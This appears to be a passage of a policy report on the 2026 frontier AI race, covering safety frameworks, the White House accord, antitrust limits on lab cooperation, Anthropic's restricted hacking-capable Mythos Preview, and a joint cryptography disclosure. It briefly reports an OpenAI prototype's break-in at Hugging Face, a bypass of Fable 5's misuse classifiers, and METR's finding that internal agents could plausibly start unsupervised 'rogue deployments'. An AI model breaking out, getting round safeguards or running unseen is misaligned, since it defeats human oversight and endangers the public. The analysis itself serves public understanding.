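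There is a reasonable case for conditional rules, because one lab's restraint protects people much less once a rival has released a dangerous capability to everyone. But the lab itself decides whether the condition has been met, and it can change the rules. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the same weeks that it had to apply it to Astra. The company told Axios that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a fair reason to update it, but outsiders would have more confidence in a standard that the lab couldn't revise while judging its own model.

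### Investors, staff and a lawsuit

The labs have made spending commitments that are easier to meet if they release often. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures that Fortune reported in October. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported that Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than they bring in because of the spending boom. Anthropic has no advertising business, so it has to meet its own commitments mostly from sales of Claude and money from investors.

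Anthropic's sales averaged about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, delaying it by four weeks would cost the company roughly $520 million in sales, almost as much as its operating loss for the whole quarter. Much of its spending on compute would continue during the delay.

Stock listings add to this pressure because investors see the results every quarter. Anthropic is now listed, and OpenAI is preparing for an expected listing. Still, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while it was preparing. A serious incident just before a listing could cost a company far more than a late model, so investors may sometimes give it a reason to be careful.

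Staff have also pressed the labs to act more responsibly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In a passage from Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon describes an atmosphere "of almost resignation" among colleagues, who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade but judged current models to be low-risk. The estimate was personal and does little to answer Coxon's main complaint about the race.

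Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR shortly before Coxon left. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Benton thinks luck was part of the reason Anthropic hadn't had an incident as serious as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

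OpenAI has lost several senior safety staff too, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Its decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra support its claim about slowing down, but they don't show whether it slowed down enough.

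Freedman thinks more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused some work in August. If so, the threat of leaving can change what a lab does, but people who have already left can no longer make that threat. Bengio's advice would therefore work best if many people followed it at once, or if those who stayed said clearly what would make them leave.

On 12 November, non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. An order against all five would remove the fear of losing ground to another American lab, though not to a Chinese one. The suit could also lead executives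 to say less about the risks, since it uses their statements against them.

### The White House accord

The labs have asked for help with slowing down. Axios reported in August that all the frontier companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down so that safeguards could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The US Treasury replied that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

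If the best Chinese models are about three months behind the best American ones, a joint one-month pause by American labs would use up part of the American lead. A six-month pause could use up all of it, unless Chinese labs depend so heavily on American models' answers that they would slow down too.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chip designer Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight, which Gan describes:

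1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, for example in hacking and biology;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it creates no legally binding rules. It has no penalties, doesn't limit how fast labs develop or release models, and doesn't require them to publish the audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

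The outside auditor may be the most useful part of the accord. One day before the signing, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra based on its own tests and standards. Jasper Jackson of the newsletter Transformer thought this looked like the right decision but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it. Under the accord, an auditor could object if a lab released a similar model anyway, but the lab would still decide. Better safety work could also encourage labs to go faster, which in Gan's model offsets 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

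### What competition law allows

The labs would have to agree on a rule on speed, or a government would have to impose one. American antitrust law makes an agreement risky. Courts generally treat a deal between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal, whatever its purpose. They judge many other agreements by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

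If three labs share a test for deceptive behaviour, each can still sell what it likes, and customers may get safer products. If the labs agree that none will release a model that fails the test, the agreement starts to limit what customers can buy. If they agree to release nothing for six months, it looks very much like a restriction of output. A good motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

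Felstead lists ways labs could cooperate, including sharing incident reports, pooling compute for safety work and pausing jointly when a model crosses a safety threshold. Some cooperation already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust prosecution can deter labs from going further. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what the law permits. The same year, American regulators stopped using joint guidelines, in place since 2000, that recognised that customers can benefit when competitors collaborate.

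The law firm Crowell & Moring, whose analysis Gan cites, says the accord's regular meetings may themselves raise antitrust concerns. The Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying work on joint standards. This probably helps the labs as long as they discuss safety tests and avoid prices and launch dates. Gan would also separate rules on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting the research rules from antitrust law would be harmless. Labs could use an exemption to protect their profits, for example by delaying a cheaper model and calling the delay a safety measure.

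Antitrust law doesn't stop a lab from slowing down alone, as OpenAI did. It also wouldn't stop Congress from setting the same limit for every lab, since the companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other. In early September, two lawmakers introduced a bill to pause AI development, but Semafor described it as largely symbolic.

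## What is gained and lost by holding back a strong agent

A lab can develop models at full speed and still limit who gets them. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards against misuse.

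### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named the programme for these organisations Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

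Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely, and wanted defenders to have them first. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous requests, and planned to test new ones on a less risky model. Limited computing capacity may have been another reason, though Anthropic didn't mention it. When Fable 5 came out, the company planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once there was enough capacity.

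### How large the jump was

A hacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do damage. Epoch AI looked at the public evidence on both skills in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into a hacking version of its capabilities index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

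The gain in finding flaws is less clear. The number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

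So the restriction mainly kept a new ability to write exploits away from attackers. Defenders may have gained as much from Anthropic's money and the attention as from the model.

### Fable 5's terms

Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days. For a million tokens, Fable 5 cost $10 for input and $50 for output, which is 40% of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners could move to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards.

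Three days after the release, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work and that every other model it tested could write the same code. According to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the ban.

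Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls after 18 days. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

### How soon rivals caught up

GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Mythos Preview. Epoch says the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners used was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and that some people thought the two models were equally good because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview.

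In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack on a simulated network in AISI's hacking tests. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

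| Rival model | Available | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Late April | Close to the early Mythos Preview, well below the partners' version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | By late July | Ahead of Mythos 5 on the 32-step attack |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | End of July | 17 steps on average, against 22 for the early Mythos Preview |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | End of August | 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier |

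The Decoder reported GPT-5.6 Sol's result. Mythos 5 is at least roughly as good as Mythos Preview, so OpenAI needed at most about three and a half months to pass Mythos Preview on this test.

Open-weight models took longer to reach similar cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, performed on average about as well on a 32-step attack as Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting one.

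If open-weight models are six to seven months behind on hacking, one should have matched Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026. The published tests don't show that this happened. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out around the start of December, is a plausible candidate because of its strong general scores, but those don't measure hacking.

The forecast may also have predicted too early a date. It treats Mythos Preview as an ordinary frontier model, although the model was about seven months ahead of the trend. If closed models had followed the trend, they would have reached its level in November 2026, and open-weight models would follow in May or June 2027, or between January and December 2027 given Epoch's margin of error. Open-weight models could reach that level sooner, since GPT-5.6 Sol also beat the trend and open-weight developers can learn from both models.

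A rival with a closed model can catch up without making the ability available to attackers. OpenAI offered two specialised hacking models, GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to members of its Daybreak programme, according to Techzine. It also restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first. The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore probably gave defenders at least six months before attackers could download an equally good model. Defenders would have had less time if OpenAI had sold the same ability to anyone.

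### What defenders can do with the time

Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in a hospital's software in week 6. The software's maker publishes a fix in week 10, and the hospital installs it in its next quarterly update, in week 23. A 15-week head start would end while the hospital was still exposed, but a 26-week head start would give it enough time to install the fix.

The riskiest period is between weeks 10 and 23, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find what the maker fixed. A model that is good at writing exploits makes this much faster. Extra time therefore helps only if organisations also install patches faster, which Epoch expects will be necessary once such models are widely available.

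Defenders used some of the time gained by holding back the agent. Firefox's developers dealt with more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined, according to a headline in *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that the two companies and others urged everyone in August to use this "defenders' window". This evidence doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented, which would be very hard to measure.

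A second argument for restriction is that a lab can learn how a model behaves before millions of people use it. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff in the month before Fable 5's release. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But AISI had made progress towards one after only brief testing.

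The government intervened three days after the release, which is a reason to doubt how much Anthropic learned in the nine weeks. But the bypass seems to have been minor. CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed with Anthropic that both were very strong.

### What everyone else gave up

Restriction also favours the organisations given access. The partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so competitors outside the group had to work without the best model. At first, a confidentiality agreement stopped partners from sharing their findings with others. Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, asked Anthropic to lift the ban on sharing, and his office later thanked the company for acting on his concerns (*Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*).

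A repair to Linux or OpenBSD protects everyone who uses the software, including the partners' competitors. By June, Anthropic had widened access to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Since October, any qualifying security team has been able to apply for one of three levels of access. This is fairer than a list of invited companies, but it came six months later, and Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

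The June suspension was a small example of the opposite problem, in which defenders lose a model they rely on. Technology leaders complained in a letter that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Some of them had commercial reasons to complain, but a security team still can't plan around a tool that may be withdrawn without warning.

Outsiders also can't check a lab's claims about a model they can't use. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the model sounded overhyped and wanted to know what part people had played in finding the flaws. Government testers and partners answered some of these doubts within two months, and their evidence mostly supported Anthropic's claims about exploits. But the confusion between the two versions of Mythos Preview would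 have been much easier to clear up if anyone could have tested both.

The third objection is that the lab keeps the advantage for itself. Anthropic's researchers kept using Mythos Preview, and in July they described two new attacks on cryptography in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, but neither affects systems in use. According to Fudan University, the company had also reported a 52-fold speed-up on a code optimisation task. A speed-up that large on one kind of task makes the model valuable to a lab, even though it doesn't make research as a whole 52 times as fast.

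Anthropic could have used the model to speed up its own research even if it had sold it to everyone. Restricting the model stops rivals from buying it to do the same, as with the unreleased Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. A lab that restricts a model for safety therefore also protects its lead, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

Holding back its best model didn't visibly hurt Anthropic's sales. The company's revenue grew about 2.5-fold in the second quarter of 2026, when the public could use a Mythos-class model for only three days. It might have sold even more with a full release.

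### When the best models are out of sight

A gap between a lab's internal and public models makes it harder for everyone else to make good decisions. Suppose a leader's public model scores 160 on Epoch's general index and its internal one scores 165. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the internal model is roughly four months ahead. A rival that reaches 160 thinks it has caught up, and might agree to a joint slowdown that preserves the leader's advantage. If the rival wrongly suspects a much larger lead, it might cut its testing to close the gap.

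Customers may sign a long contract with one lab just before another releases something much better. Governments may write rules only for the abilities they can see. Anthropic promised in June to give the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. But the promise applies "before broad release", so it may not cover a model that Anthropic never intends to sell.

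An internal model can be dangerous too. Fudenberg and Koh, in their model of how hidden progress undermines a joint slowdown, assume that a model creates neither profit nor risk until its maker deploys it. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit this assumption. The company said in its disclosure, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the pre-release model involved was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. If internal models carry risks, secret racing is more dangerous for the public than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies. It is also somewhat less attractive to the labs, since they face those risks sooner.

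The best evidence on the size of the gap comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR found none that was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May, according to a summary by URIBurner (2026).

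This finding is only partly reassuring. METR studied the internal models in February and March, so public information had at least seven weeks to catch up. "Publicly documented" presumably also includes Mythos Preview, which few people could use. The finding is compatible with a gap of two or three months between what labs had and what customers could buy. The delay for individual models has sometimes been longer, such as seven months for GPT-4.

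In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning they would run without people knowing. So even a short delay between internal use and release matters if the agents are poorly supervised during it.

### Two rivals keep the same secret

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

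The labs told the US government about their findings, restricted access to them, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks. Both labs plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that don't share the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

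The US National Security Agency had already told operators of national security systems on 2 December to make the same move immediately. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

Cooperation was easy in this case. Neither company sells attacks on cryptography, so they gave up little income. Both had made discoveries of their own, so neither had to let the other get ahead. If one broke its word by publishing, the other would know at once, whereas a lab that secretly speeds up its research may go unnoticed for months.

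The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research, but neither announced a pause. They argued that testing gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two labs found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third lab could well be next. That supports their argument, but it also means their silence may not protect anyone for long.

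Keeping the dates secret also has a drawback, because outsiders can't tell how long the labs' internal models have had this ability, or how far ahead they are of anything on sale. A bank deciding how urgently to replace its encryption can't examine the methods either, so it has to trust the two labs and the agencies they informed.
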